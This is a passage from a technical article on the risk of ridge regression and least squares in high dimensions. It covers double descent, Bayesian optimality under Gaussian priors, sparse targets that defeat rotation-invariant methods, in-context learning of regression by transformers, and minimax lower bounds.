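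The variance causes the peak because it contains the sum of 1/s over the nonzero sample eigenvalues s. The lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur curve, (1 − √γ)², reaches zero at γ = 1, where noise in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues dominates the estimate. Beyond γ = 1, the edge moves away from zero again. The expected squared length of the fitted weights follows the same pattern. For γ > 1, its limit is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which is 13.6 at γ = 1.1 and 3 at γ = 2, compared with 4 for the true weights.

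In *Moment Bounds for Condition Numbers and Singular Values*, Sarkar, Khare and Srivastava (2026) study the condition number of X, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. They show that for Gaussian features whose covariance has eigenvalues bounded away from zero and infinity, all moments of the condition number stay bounded when γ differs from 1, and its expectation diverges when γ = 1. They also give a continuous feature distribution, with tails as light as a Gaussian's, for which every negative moment of the smallest singular value is infinite. The expected risk of ordinary least squares over draws of X is then infinite too, even though the risk of a typical draw can be moderate. Ridge regression avoids this because its penalty keeps the inverse bounded.

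The peak does not depend on isotropic features. Below γ = 1 the formula is the same for every Σ with eigenvalues bounded away from zero. Above it, letting λ go to zero in the formula for R(λ) gives an average excess risk of

r²/(γv(0)) + σ²[v′(0)/v(0)² − 1],

and its second term diverges as γ falls to 1.

In the isotropic model, the unpenalised risk is lowest at small γ, where samples are plentiful, so overparameterisation brings no benefit of its own. It can help when the added features capture signal that the model previously missed. Hastie and colleagues study a version in which the response depends on many independent features but the analyst fits only some of them, so the omitted ones act as extra noise. Suppose r² = 5, σ² = 1, and the fitted features miss a share (1 + γ)^(−1.5) of the signal. Under their formula, the interpolator's lowest excess risk is then about 4.3, near γ = 3.5,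 compared with a minimum of 4.9 below γ = 1. Tuned ridge regression reaches 3.7 in the same model near γ = 1.2, close to where the interpolator's risk is highest.

### Tuned ridge regression has no peak

In the table, the risk of tuned ridge regression simply rises with γ. A short argument shows why more data cannot hurt it on average. Since nλ* = pσ²/r², the excess risk averaged over an isotropic prior is

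σ² tr[Σ(XᵀX + (pσ²/r²)I)⁻¹].

The multiple of the identity doesn't depend on n. A new sample x adds xxᵀ to XᵀX, so the matrix in brackets grows or stays the same in every direction. Its inverse and the trace therefore cannot increase. This holds for every Σ, n, p and new sample, provided the noise variance is the same for all samples.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, call this kind of monotonicity trivial for an optimal Bayesian estimator. They prove the stronger result that, for isotropic Gaussian features and any fixed β, the expected risk of tuned ridge regression never rises with n. They use the rotational symmetry of the features to replace β by its length, so the best penalty is the same multiple of the identity for all n, with ‖β‖² in place of r². The proof also uses the fact that adding a row to X cannot lower any of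 its singular values. Penalties above the best one also give a risk that never rises with n. A matching result holds for model size: when a model is fitted to a random projection of the features onto d dimensions, its tuned risk never increases with d.

*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) proves that, for general Σ and an isotropic prior, the limiting risk of tuned ridge regression increases with γ for all γ > 0. Dobriban and Sheng had shown this for Σ = I. Wu and Xu left the case of anisotropic priors open because the best penalty then has no convenient formula.

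Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the features need not be isotropic, even for a fixed β. In one of their simulations, half of the 30 features had variance 10 and half had variance 1, with β almost entirely on the low-variance features. Unpenalized least squares showed two peaks, near n = 15 and n = 30, while tuned ridge regression showed none. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved the conjecture in the proportional limit, holding fixed the signal strength, the noise strength and the distribution of the signal over the eigenvectors as γ varies.

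The argument that the limiting risk of tuned ridge regression increases with p/n uses a different estimator, the average of the minimum-norm interpolators fitted to every subsample of k training points. With the best choice of k, this average has the same limiting risk as tuned ridge regression. For a fixed ratio p/k, its risk increases with p/n. A larger p/n also leaves fewer values of p/k to choose from, because a subsample cannot be larger than the data set, so the risk at the best k increases as well.

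In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) extend the result to test data from a different distribution than the training data. They also prove a partial converse, in which a badly chosen penalty makes the risk non-monotone, so the result requires tuning the penalty.

Equal noise across samples is also needed to guarantee that tuned risk doesn't rise with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, where each sample contains only one of them. With probability 0.98 it contains the first, and the response is exactly 1. Otherwise it contains the second, and the response is pure noise, +20 or −20. Going from one sample to two raises the tuned risk from below 8.157 to above 8.179. The noisy feature needs a heavy penalty and the clean one needs a light penalty, but both get the same λ.

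### Strong and weak signals

The formula for R* also shows how the difficulty of prediction changes with signal strength. If σ² = 1 and r² grows, the penalty λ* = γ/r² shrinks to zero, so R* depends on how λv(−λ) behaves for small λ. Dobriban and Wager derive this behavior for any H whose eigenvalues are bounded away from zero and infinity.

If γ < 1, a fraction 1 − γ of the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix XXᵀ/n are zero. Each adds a term 1/λ to the average v, so as the signal grows, λv tends to 1 − γ and the risk tends to 1/(1 − γ), the value for ordinary least squares. If γ > 1, the matrix has no zero eigenvalues and v tends to a finite v(0), so the risk grows like r²/(γv(0)). If γ = 1, λv² tends to the average of 1/t over the eigenvalues t of Σ, and the risk grows in proportion to r.

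With Σ = I, raising r² from 100 to 10,000 changes the excess risk as follows:

- from 0.98 to 1.00 at γ = 0.5
- from 9.5 to 99.5 at γ = 1
- from 51 to 5,001 at γ = 2

Liang and Srebro derived these three rates for identity covariance in 2010 and conjectured that they hold in general. Dobriban and Wager confirmed this and showed that Σ affects only the constants.

The constants can matter a good deal. At γ = 2 with Σ = I, v(0) is 1, and tuned ridge regression misses half of a strong signal. If instead half the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.8 and half are 0.2, the average feature variance is still 1, but v(0) is 1.67 and tuned ridge regression misses only 30%. The interpolator's bias is exactly r²/(γv(0)), so when γ is above 1 and the signal is very strong, tuning the penalty reduces the total error by only a tiny fraction.

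For very weak signals, the excess risk is approximately r² times the average eigenvalue of Σ. This is the error of predicting zero, and to first order it doesn't depend on γ.

### Prediction against estimation

The expected squared error in the weights themselves, E‖β̂ − β‖², has an equally simple limit under the isotropic prior. At λ*, with σ² = 1, it is R_E = γm(−λ*). The prediction risk is R_P = 1/(λ*v(−λ*)), and m and v determine each other. Substituting one into the other gives what Dobriban and Wager call an inaccuracy principle:

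1 − 1/R_P = γ(1 − R_E/r²).

The formula relating prediction risk to estimation error does not depend on Σ. For a given γ and r², any change in the correlations between features that lowers the prediction risk must raise the estimation error.

At γ = 2 and r² = 4, the excess prediction risk and the estimation error are necessarily equal when Σ = I, and both are 2.56. When half the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.8 and half are 0.2, the excess prediction risk falls to 1.98 and the estimation error rises to 2.67. Predictions improve because most of the variation in the response now lies along the half of the directions where the data are most informative. The data contain less information about the weights along the other half, which matter little for prediction but count fully towards the estimation error.

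At γ = 1 the relation becomes R_P · R_E = r². Since λ* minimises both errors, their product is at least r² at every other penalty.

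## What the Gaussian shape adds

As stated earlier, ridge regression at λ* has the lowest average risk of any estimator if the prior is isotropic Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian. The proof uses the posterior, the distribution of the true weights given the data.

### The posterior

Suppose the true weights β have the distribution N(0, (r²/p)I) and the noise has the distribution N(0, σ²I). Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability density of the observed responses. Minus the logarithm of this product is, up to a constant,

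‖y − Xb‖²/(2σ²) + p‖b‖²/(2r²).

Multiplying by 2σ²/n turns this into the ridge objective ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖², with λ = pσ²/(nr²) = γσ²/r² = λ*. The most probable weight vector is therefore the ridge estimate at λ*. Because the expression is quadratic in b, the posterior is also Gaussian, and its mean coincides with its peak. Completing the square gives

mean m = (Σ̂ + λ*I)⁻¹Xᵀy/n

covariance C = (σ²/n)(Σ̂ + λ*I)⁻¹.

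The responses y affect only the posterior mean, and the remaining uncertainty, C, depends only on the features. *Exact results on high-dimensional linear regression via statistical physics* (Mozeika, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021) derives the same posterior and extends the calculation to an unknown noise variance.

Now take any estimate b̂ computed from X and y, by whatever method. Its excess risk, averaged over the posterior, is

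(b̂ − m)ᵀΣ(b̂ − m) + tr(ΣC).

There is no cross term because β − m averages to zero. The second term doesn't depend on b̂, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when b̂ = m. So no estimator has a lower average risk than ridge regression at λ*, whatever Σ is. The minimum risk, tr(ΣC), equals (σ²/n) tr[Σ(Σ̂ + λ*I)⁻¹], the formula obtained earlier by combining the bias and variance.

In the two-feature example with noise variance 1 and r² = 1, the posterior mean is (2, 1)y/7. The posterior variance is 1/7 along x and 1/2, the same as the prior variance, along the perpendicular direction u. Weighting these by the feature variances in the same two directions, 3.4 and 1.6, gives 3.4/7 + 1.6/2 = 1.29, the lowest total in the earlier table.

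### Best overall and best linear

The posterior mean minimises the average squared error under any prior. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, it is also linear in y. With another prior of the same covariance, it is usually nonlinear, and then it has a lower average squared error than ridge regression.

Ridge regression at λ* is still the best linear estimator under the other prior, because no linear estimator beats it under the Gaussian prior and a linear estimator's average risk depends only on the prior's mean and covariance.

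Under a non-Gaussian prior, the best estimator overall can have zero error even when the best linear estimator does not. In the two-feature example without noise, the single response is 2β₁ + β₂. The coin-flip prior makes each weight +1/√2 or −1/√2, so the response has four possible values, about ±2.12 and ±0.71. Each value corresponds to exactly one pair of signs, so a lookup table recovers both weights exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator, which is the best linear estimator here, has an average excess risk of 0.8. Under a Gaussian prior with the same covariance, no method can do better than 0.8.

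Stark and Steinberger state that the random-effects assumption alone makes ridge regression at λ* a Bayes estimator, so that no other estimator has lower risk. The coin-flip prior is a counterexample to this claim, since it satisfies their assumption. Their comparisons of ridge regression with gradient descent are unaffected, because gradient descent with preset tuning is linear in y.

The argument also shows that the Gaussian prior is the hardest one for a given covariance and Gaussian noise. Ridge regression has the same average risk under every prior with that covariance. No method can achieve a lower average risk if the weights are Gaussian, but if they aren't, a method that exploits the shape of their prior can improve on ridge regression.

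### Sparse truths

The gap matters in practice when most of the true weights are zero. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 samples, the sample covariance is exactly the identity, and the noise variance is 1. One weight, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. This prior has mean zero and covariance I/1,000, the same as an isotropic Gaussian prior with r² = 1.

With m samples per feature, the average excess risk of ridge regression at λ* is σ²/(σ² + m), which here is 1/11, or 0.091. A cruder method computes the least-squares coefficients, keeps the largest in magnitude and sets the others to zero. The noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the nonzero weight stands out by 100 standard deviations. The only remaining error is the noise in that one coefficient, so the excess risk is 0.0001, about 900 times lower than for ridge regression.

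In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues show that this weakness extends far beyond ridge regression. The paper appeared in 2025 as *How rotation invariant algorithms are fooled by noise on sparse targets*. An algorithm is rotation invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Least squares and ridge regression have this property. So does any neural network trained by gradient descent whose first layer is fully connected and has initial weights drawn from a rotationally symmetric distribution.

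In their problem the true weight vector is fixed, with a single 1 in the first position. The training inputs are m copies of a randomly rotated set of p perpendicular vectors, so n = mp. They prove that every rotation-invariant algorithm has an expected excess risk of at least

((p − 1)/p) · σ²/(σ² + m).

The proof uses a prior even though the true weights are fixed. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected loss for every rotated version of the true weights, so its loss equals the average over all rotations. This average is the expected loss under a uniform prior for β on the unit sphere, and no algorithm can do better than the posterior mean under that prior. That posterior mean has no simple formula. But a high-dimensional Gaussian vector has nearly constant length, and earlier results of Marchand and Dicker imply that ridge regression comes within a fraction 1/p of the optimum.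 The formula for the Gaussian prior then gives the bound. Ridge regression is essentially the best rotation-invariant method for this problem, but it still performs poorly.

Previous lower bounds of this kind became trivial once n reached p, because p independent noiseless samples determine the weights exactly. With noise, the disadvantage persists however large n is. Warmuth and coauthors contrast it with a multiplicative update, a variant of gradient descent in which each weight's step size grows with the weight itself. Weights that start at zero and receive little signal stay small, while the relevant weight grows faster and faster. When stopped after 4√p steps, this method has an error of order σ² log(p)/(mp).

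For p = 1,024, m = 120 and σ² = 1, the theorem guarantees that the multiplicative update has an error below 0.0012 with probability 99.9%, while rotation-invariant methods have an expected error of at least 0.0083. In simulations with 1,024 features, gradient descent and ridge regression matched the lower bound, and the multiplicative update did far better than its guarantee.

The theorem requires the input distribution to be rotationally symmetric. If the first feature had twice the scale of the others, the true weight vector would lie along the leading principal component of the data, and a rotation-invariant algorithm could find it there. To test whether real data have structure that helps in this way, Warmuth and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. A fully connected network and a "spindly" one, in which a product of two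 parameters replaces each first-layer weight, both classified 85% of the test images correctly. After the researchers added as many pure-noise pixels as real ones, the spindly network stayed at 85% and the fully connected network fell to 71%. Gradient descent on the fully connected network evidently did not exploit the structure of the images well enough to ignore the noise.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, prove a similar result for logistic regression, where each response is a yes-or-no label. The features are isotropic Gaussian and only s of the p weights are nonzero. If the true probability of each label were available, slightly more than p samples would determine the weights exactly. With only the labels, their randomness acts as noise, and every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess risk of at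 least a constant times (p − 1)/n. The proof can't use ridge regression, because the posterior under a logistic model isn't Gaussian even when the prior is, so they study the posterior on the sphere directly.

For comparison, they give a rate of s log(p)/n for gradient descent on a spindly model with early stopping. This half of the result is weaker than the rate suggests, because their bound on the squared error of the weights contains an extra term that does not shrink with n. The term is about 0.03 for true weights of length 1. The rate is still attainable, since it matches the known optimum for sparse logistic regression up to a small change in the logarithm. In their simulation with 50 features, 5 of them relevant, and 1,000 samples, the spindly model had the lower validation error.

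Dicker had already said that methods that ignore the choice of coordinates are appropriate when one knows little about how the individual features relate to the response. To know that the true weights are sparse is to know something about that relationship. Sparsity makes the given coordinates special, which an isotropic Gaussian prior cannot express.

### Estimating the penalty

Using λ* = γσ²/r² requires the noise variance and the signal strength. When there are fewer features than samples, the ordinary least squares residuals give an estimate of σ², ‖y − Xβ̂‖²/(n − p). The mean squared response estimates βᵀΣβ + σ², so subtracting the estimate of σ² gives an estimate of βᵀΣβ, the strength of the signal in the responses. Dicker proves that, for his version of ridge regression, which penalises βᵀΣβ, an estimated signal-to-noise ratio gives the same asymptotic risk as the true one when γ is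 below 1. Once p reaches n, the residuals are all zero and this estimate of σ² can't be used.

Stark and Steinberger use two other summaries of the data, which also work when p exceeds n. Let m₁ = tr(Σ̂)/p and m₂ = tr(Σ̂²)/p. Under an isotropic prior, the trace identity gives

E‖y‖²/n = r²m₁ + σ²

E‖Xᵀy‖²/n² = r²m₂ + σ²γm₁.

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Replacing the expectations by the observed values and solving gives

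r̂² = (‖Xᵀy‖²/n² − γm₁‖y‖²/n) / (m₂ − γm₁²)

σ̂² = ‖y‖²/n − m₁r̂².

In the earlier example with Σ = I, γ = 2, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ to 3. The two observed quantities are then close to 5 and 14, and the formulas return r̂² = 4 and σ̂² = 1.

The calculation takes about as much computation as one ridge fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation takes about that much for each candidate penalty, so trying 100 penalties takes roughly 100 times as much. Moderate errors in the estimate do little harm. In the same example, halving or doubling the penalty raises the excess risk only from 2.56 to 2.61 or 2.62.

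The shortcut depends on isotropy. For a fixed β, r̂² tends to βᵀΣ²β divided by the average squared eigenvalue of Σ, which equals ‖β‖² only if β has no tendency to lie along high-variance or low-variance directions. Suppose half the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.8 and half are 0.2, with ‖β‖² = 4 and σ² = 1. If β lies entirely in the high-variance half, the estimates tend to r̂² = 7.9 and σ̂² = 0.30, and the penalty is 0.04γ instead of 0.25γ. If β lies entirely in the low-variance half, r̂² tends to only 0.10 and the penalty is 17γ. Cross-validation avoids this problem because it measures prediction error directly. Stark and Steinberger cite a 2021 proof by Patil and coworkers that it tunes ridge regression consistently without the random-effects assumption.

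### A prior centred in the wrong place

An analyst may have a guess β₀ at the weights, for example from a model fitted to related data. The natural prior is then a Gaussian centred at β₀, and the estimator penalises ‖b − β₀‖² instead of ‖b‖². Tiomoko and Schnoor (2025), in *Incorporating Priors in Learning*, derive this estimator's risk in the proportional regime for fixed true weights.

One can understand their result by subtracting the guess's predictions from the responses. What remains is

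y − Xβ₀ = X(β − β₀) + ε,

an ordinary regression problem with true weights β − β₀. The estimator applies ridge regression to it and adds β₀ back at the end. With isotropic features, the risk therefore depends on the guess only through the squared distance S = ‖β − β₀‖², which takes the place of r² in every formula. The best penalty becomes γσ²/S. (The paper prints σ²/[S(1 − γ)] for γ below 1, which contradicts its own risk formula.)

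In the example with γ = 2, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 4, a guess with S = 1 lowers the excess risk of tuned ridge regression from 2.56 to 0.78. A guess with the same length as β but perpendicular to it has S = 8. Even with the best penalty for that S, this guess raises the excess risk to 4.70, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

A guess helps only if it is closer to the truth than the origin is. If the guess has the same length as the truth, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. Shrinking the guess relaxes this requirement. If the cosine of the angle is ρ > 0, multiplying the guess by ρ gives S = (1 − ρ²)‖β‖², which is always better than having no guess. When features are correlated, the risk depends on the component of β − β₀ along each eigenvector of Σ, not just on the distance.

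### When the prior is a fact

In most applications nobody draws the true weights from a distribution, except in experiments on in-context learning. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, can learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. To study this, researchers train transformers on artificial regression problems. For each prompt, they draw a weight vector from the prior, use it to generate n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and add a new x whose response the network must predict. Training therefore minimises the prediction error averaged over the prior.

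Garg and coworkers introduced this design in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They used 20 features, no noise, and weights and inputs from N(0, I). Without noise, λ* is zero, so the optimal method is the minimum-norm least-squares fit. Its average squared error after n examples is 20 − n until it reaches zero at the twentieth example, and it stays zero after that. They compared the trained transformer with this fit and with two simpler methods, nearest neighbours and averaging yᵢxᵢ to estimate the weights. The transformer performed about as well as least squares.

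When every prompt has fresh Gaussian weights, the network trains on samples from the prior itself. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and coworkers instead trained on a fixed collection of k weight vectors. The best predictor for those prompts is the posterior mean under a prior that puts probability 1/k on each vector. It is a weighted average of the k vectors, with the weight on wⱼ proportional to exp(−‖y − Xwⱼ‖²/(2σ²)). This predictor is nonlinear and does very well on the k training tasks, but it can't represent a new task outside their span. For large k, the collection has nearly the same covariance as the Gaussian it was drawn from, so ridge regression is close to the best linear method for both.

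The experiment thus tests whether the transformer learns the exact shape of its training prior or something more like the Gaussian behind it. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) summarises the findings in terms of a threshold in k. Below the threshold, the transformer behaves like the Bayesian estimator for the finite collection. Above it, the transformer's performance approaches that of ridge regression, including on tasks not seen in training. It then no longer matches the optimal predictor for its own training distribution, hence the "non-Bayesian" in the original paper's title.

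Lu and coauthors explain the threshold using a solvable model, a single layer of linear attention. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to combine inputs, and the linear version omits the usual normalisation. After some simplification, the layer estimates the weights by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the prompt and multiplying the average by a learned matrix Γ. Since Γ has about p² entries, the number of training prompts has to grow like p², while n and k grow in proportion to p. In this limit they derive the exact error on new tasks and on the training tasks. The layer memorises the training tasks when there are few of them and generalises to new tasks when there are many. The error on new tasks also shows a double-descent peak as the number of training prompts grows. Experiments with full transformers showed the same scaling.

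This layer is a much weaker learner than ridge regression because it uses the same Γ for every prompt, whereas ridge regression inverts each prompt's sample covariance. With features of unit variance, r² = 1, σ² = 0.01 and two examples per feature, the best Γ gives an excess risk of 0.34, compared with 0.01 for ridge regression at λ*. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how the training tasks shape what the network learns than for predicting how well a full transformer performs.

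Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, use the same layer to ask what happens when the test weights come from a prior with a different covariance. The answer is easiest to see with unlimited training prompts and tasks. Let the training prior have variance c/p along some direction, where c averages 1 over all directions. The optimal Γ multiplies that direction by c/(c + s), with s = γ(1 + σ²). Directions in which the training weights varied little therefore undergo heavy shrinkage. If the test weights have the same expected squared length, the excess risk is the average over directions of

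c′ · (s/(c + s))² + s · (c/(c + s))²,

where c′ is the test prior's counterpart of c. Only the first term depends on how the test weights are distributed over directions.

The table uses this formula with γ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01. The anisotropic training prior has c = 1.8 in half the directions ("strong") and c = 0.2 in the other half ("weak").

| Test weights | Isotropic training | Anisotropic training |
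|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Same as anisotropic training | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Strong directions only | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Weak directions only | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Letey and coauthors point out that isotropic training gives the same error for every test covariance with the same trace. Anisotropic training lowers the error if the test weights favour the same directions and raises it if they don't. Testing on the strong directions alone gives the lowest error in the table, lower than testing on the training distribution. Letey and coauthors prove more generally that, when the number of training prompts exceeds p², the test prior with the lowest error for a given trace puts all its variance on the training prior's leading direction.

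Their full formula also covers a limited number of training tasks. In that case, adding tasks can raise the error if the test weights lie mostly in directions that were weak in training. With few tasks, it can also be better to train on a different prior from the one used in the test. In their example with 100 features, the task variances decline as a power law in both training and test. When tasks are scarce, a somewhat steeper decline in training lowers the test error, because the layer learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. Too steep a decline raises the error. The benefit of a steeper decline shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and it disappears with unlimited tasks and prompts because the layer then learns the best Γ for its training prior.

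Letey and colleagues also tested whether their measure of misalignment predicts the errors of a two-layer transformer with standard softmax attention and 20 features. Across many test covariances, its rank correlation with the transformer's error was 0.99. A much simpler measure, the trace of the test covariance times the inverse of the training covariance, reached 0.96, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the importance of alignment in general than for their particular formula. A standard similarity index for matrices, which does not account for limited data, reached only 0.39.

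## What an average says about one fixed truth

When a data set has one fixed β, the risk averaged over many other vectors is useful only if it is close to the risk at that β or bounds it.

### Rotation-invariant features

When the features have no preferred direction, the average risk equals the risk at a single β. Suppose the features are Gaussian with Σ = I, so XU has the same distribution as X for any orthogonal matrix U. With a rotation-invariant method such as ridge regression, the estimate rotates with the features, so β̂(y, XU) = Uᵀβ̂(y, X). This remains true with a cross-validated penalty, because rotating the features leaves the cross-validation errors unchanged, but it is not true of the lasso.

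Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, proves that such an estimator has the same expected risk at every β of a given length. For any rotation U, the responses Xβ + ε equal (XU)(Uᵀβ) + ε, so the rotated data set is an ordinary data set with true weights Uᵀβ. The estimate's error on it is a rotation of the original error and has the same length. Since some rotation turns any β into any other of the same length, the expected risk at each one equals the average over all directions.

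The expectation here is also over the training features. For a fixed X, the excess risk still depends on the direction of β, as in the first example, where the single noiseless sample is at (1, 0). If that sample points in a random direction instead, the expected excess risk is ‖β‖²/2 for every β.

Linear estimators require less symmetry because their expected bias, βᵀE[M]β, depends on the matrix M only through its average over training sets. Suppose that Σ = I and that flipping the sign of a feature or exchanging two features leaves the distribution of X unchanged. For ridge regression with a preset penalty, E[M] is then a multiple of the identity, so the expected risk again depends only on the length of β. Independent features that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability satisfy this condition, although they are not rotation invariant.

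### How far a typical β is from the average

For general Σ the risk does depend on direction, and one can ask how much it varies across draws from the prior. Let μ₁, …, μₚ be the eigenvalues of M for a given training set. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, the component of β along each eigenvector of M is r/√p times a standard normal variable zᵢ, so

βᵀMβ = (r²/p) Σᵢ μᵢzᵢ².

Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. The bias therefore has mean (r²/p) tr(M) and standard deviation (r²/p)√(2 tr(M²)), and its relative spread is

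√(2 tr(M²)) / tr(M).

For the minimum-norm interpolator with Σ = I, M is the projection Π, which has p − n eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The relative spread is √(2/(p − n)), or 6.3% for n = 500 and p = 1,000. About half of this variance comes from variation in the length of β under the prior. Among vectors of the same length, the spread is 4.5%. The noise part of the risk does not depend on β, so with r² = 4 and σ² = 1 the total excess risk is about 3, give or take 0.13.

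Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, proves a tail bound for weighted sums of squared Gaussians. Here, the bound implies that fewer than 3 in 100,000 draws of β have a bias more than 50% above the average.

The argument fails when a few directions dominate M. The relative spread is √(2/k), where k = tr(M)²/tr(M²) acts as an effective number of directions. In the two-feature example, M has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the spread is 141%. Adding features doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose the eigenvalues of Σ halve from each direction to the next, and an estimator learns the first n directions perfectly and nothing about the rest. The variances it misses are 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ and so on. The spread is then 82% however large n is. If the eigenvalues of Σ instead stay between two positive constants and the ridge penalty is fixed,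 no direction can dominate in the proportional regime, and the spread shrinks like 1/√p.

Stark and Steinberger give a cruder argument that works for any prior and any event. Suppose an approximation fails with probability 1 in 10,000 when β, the features and the noise are all random. By Markov's inequality, the vectors β at which it fails more than 1% of the time have prior probability at most 1%. The approximation is therefore reliable for most fixed β, although we can't tell from this argument which β are the exceptions.

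"Most" here means most under the prior, and in high dimensions an isotropic prior makes a large component of β along any given direction very unlikely. With p = 1,000, the probability that the squared component of β along a given eigenvector of Σ is at least r²/10 is about 10⁻²³, but a real β could still have such a component.

For example, let n = 500 and p = 1,000, with a feature variance of 50 along one direction and 1 along all the others. If r² = 1 and σ² = 25, the best penalty on average is λ* = 50. The averaged bias is then about 0.97, with a relative spread of about 5%. Despite this tight concentration, the bias for a fixed β can be far from the average, with or without a penalty. If β has length 1 and lies along the high-variance direction, the bias is about 13, because the penalty shrinks the estimate along that direction by half. Without a penalty, the bias for this β is below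 the average instead, at about 0.04 compared with 0.5.

### A prior matched to a fixed β

One can also choose the prior to match a particular β. Richards and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian features, the expected risk of ridge regression at any fixed β equals its average risk under a mean-zero prior with a suitable covariance. Let βⱼ be the component of β along vⱼ, the j-th eigenvector of Σ. If the eigenvalues are all different, the matched prior has variance βⱼ² along vⱼ and no correlation between directions. If several directions share an eigenvalue, the variance along each is the mean of their squared components.

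The reason is again a symmetry. Reversing the component of each Gaussian feature vector along vⱼ doesn't change the vectors' distribution, but it reverses the sign of every cross term βᵢβⱼvᵢᵀMvⱼ with i ≠ j, so these terms average to zero over training sets. Only the terms in the squared components βᵢ² remain, and the matched prior's average squared components equal those of the fixed truth. Where eigenvalues coincide, rotational symmetry within the shared eigenspace makes the coefficients of these squares equal.

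The two-feature example shows the cancellation. With the observation at (2, 1), the excess risk is 0.16 for β = (1, 1)/√2 and 1.44 for β = (1, −1)/√2. With the observation at (2, −1), which is equally likely under Gaussian features, the two values are swapped. The average excess risk over the two observations is 0.8 for both vectors, the same as for a prior with covariance diag(0.5, 0.5).

This equality is exact for every n and p, so a trace formula derived for random weights also applies to fixed ones. The matched prior is usually anisotropic, though, with p unknown variances. The isotropic prior matches exactly only if the squared components average r²/p within every eigenspace. For large p, it matches approximately if the squared components show no trend from high-variance to low-variance directions, because directions with similar eigenvalues contribute almost equally to the risk.

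Ayme and Loureiro extend the match to every rotation-invariant linear rule, provided the features have independent, symmetrically distributed components along the eigenvectors of Σ. They use it to show that no such rule can have lower risk at a fixed β than the best linear rule has on average under the matched prior.

Suppose, for instance, that every eigenvector contributes equally to the variance of the response, so that βⱼ² is inversely proportional to the j-th eigenvalue. With Gaussian features and no noise, every such rule misses at least 1 − (n + 2)/p of the signal. For n = 500 and p = 1,000, that is at least 49.8%, whatever the penalty or stopping time.

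### Averages as lower bounds

An average can't exceed a maximum, so if a prior puts all its probability on some set of weights, the lowest achievable average risk is at most the minimax risk, which is the lowest achievable worst-case risk over that set. This lower bound on the minimax risk is useful when some estimator has a worst-case risk close to it. The estimator with the lowest average risk need not be good in the worst case, as Ayme and Loureiro point out.

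For ordinary least squares the two meet exactly. Mourtada gives the weights independent Gaussian priors with variance s², as in the argument for p > n, but now with n ≥ p. The best achievable average risk is

(σ²/n) E tr[Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹], with λ = σ²/(ns²).

As s grows, λ falls to zero and this quantity rises to (σ²/n) E tr(ΣΣ̂⁻¹), which is the risk of ordinary least squares at every β. This proves the earlier result that no method has a lower worst-case risk than ordinary least squares.

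Mourtada then rewrites the minimax risk as σ² E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)]. Here ℓ is the leverage of a new sample, the rate at which its fitted value would change with its own response if one included it in the fit. The leverages of n + 1 samples add up to p, so their mean is p/(n + 1). Because ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is a convex function, the minimax risk is at least

σ²p/(n − p + 1)

for every feature distribution. With Gaussian features it is σ²p/(n − p − 1). For 90 features and 100 samples these are 8.2σ² and 10σ², and for larger n − p they are nearly equal, so Gaussian features are almost the easiest ones for least squares. Proofs based on information theory often lose a constant factor, whereas the Gaussian prior gives the right constant.

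When p exceeds n, the worst-case risk is finite only if the length of β is limited. Dicker considers all β with ‖β‖ = r, for Gaussian features with Σ = I and Gaussian noise. Dicker gets the lower bound from the uniform prior on the sphere of radius r. A Gaussian prior can't give it directly, since roughly half its draws are longer than r.

Averaging any estimator over all rotations produces one that rotates with the data and has a worst-case risk no higher than the original's. The averaged estimator's risk is the same everywhere on the sphere, so its worst-case risk equals its average risk under the uniform prior. The minimax risk is therefore the lowest average risk under that prior. Dicker shows that the risk of ridge regression at λ* exceeds this minimum by a term of order 1/n, as long as p/n stays away from 1.

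In the running example with γ = 2, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the limiting excess risk of 2.56 is also a worst-case lower bound. Any method, linear or not, has an excess risk of at least about 2.56 for some β of squared length 4. The same holds if β can also be shorter, because the risk of ridge regression at this penalty is highest for the longest vectors. When p/n tends to infinity, no method can improve on predicting zero in the worst case over the sphere. This does not rule out large gains when β is sparse, since the sphere also contains dense vectors.

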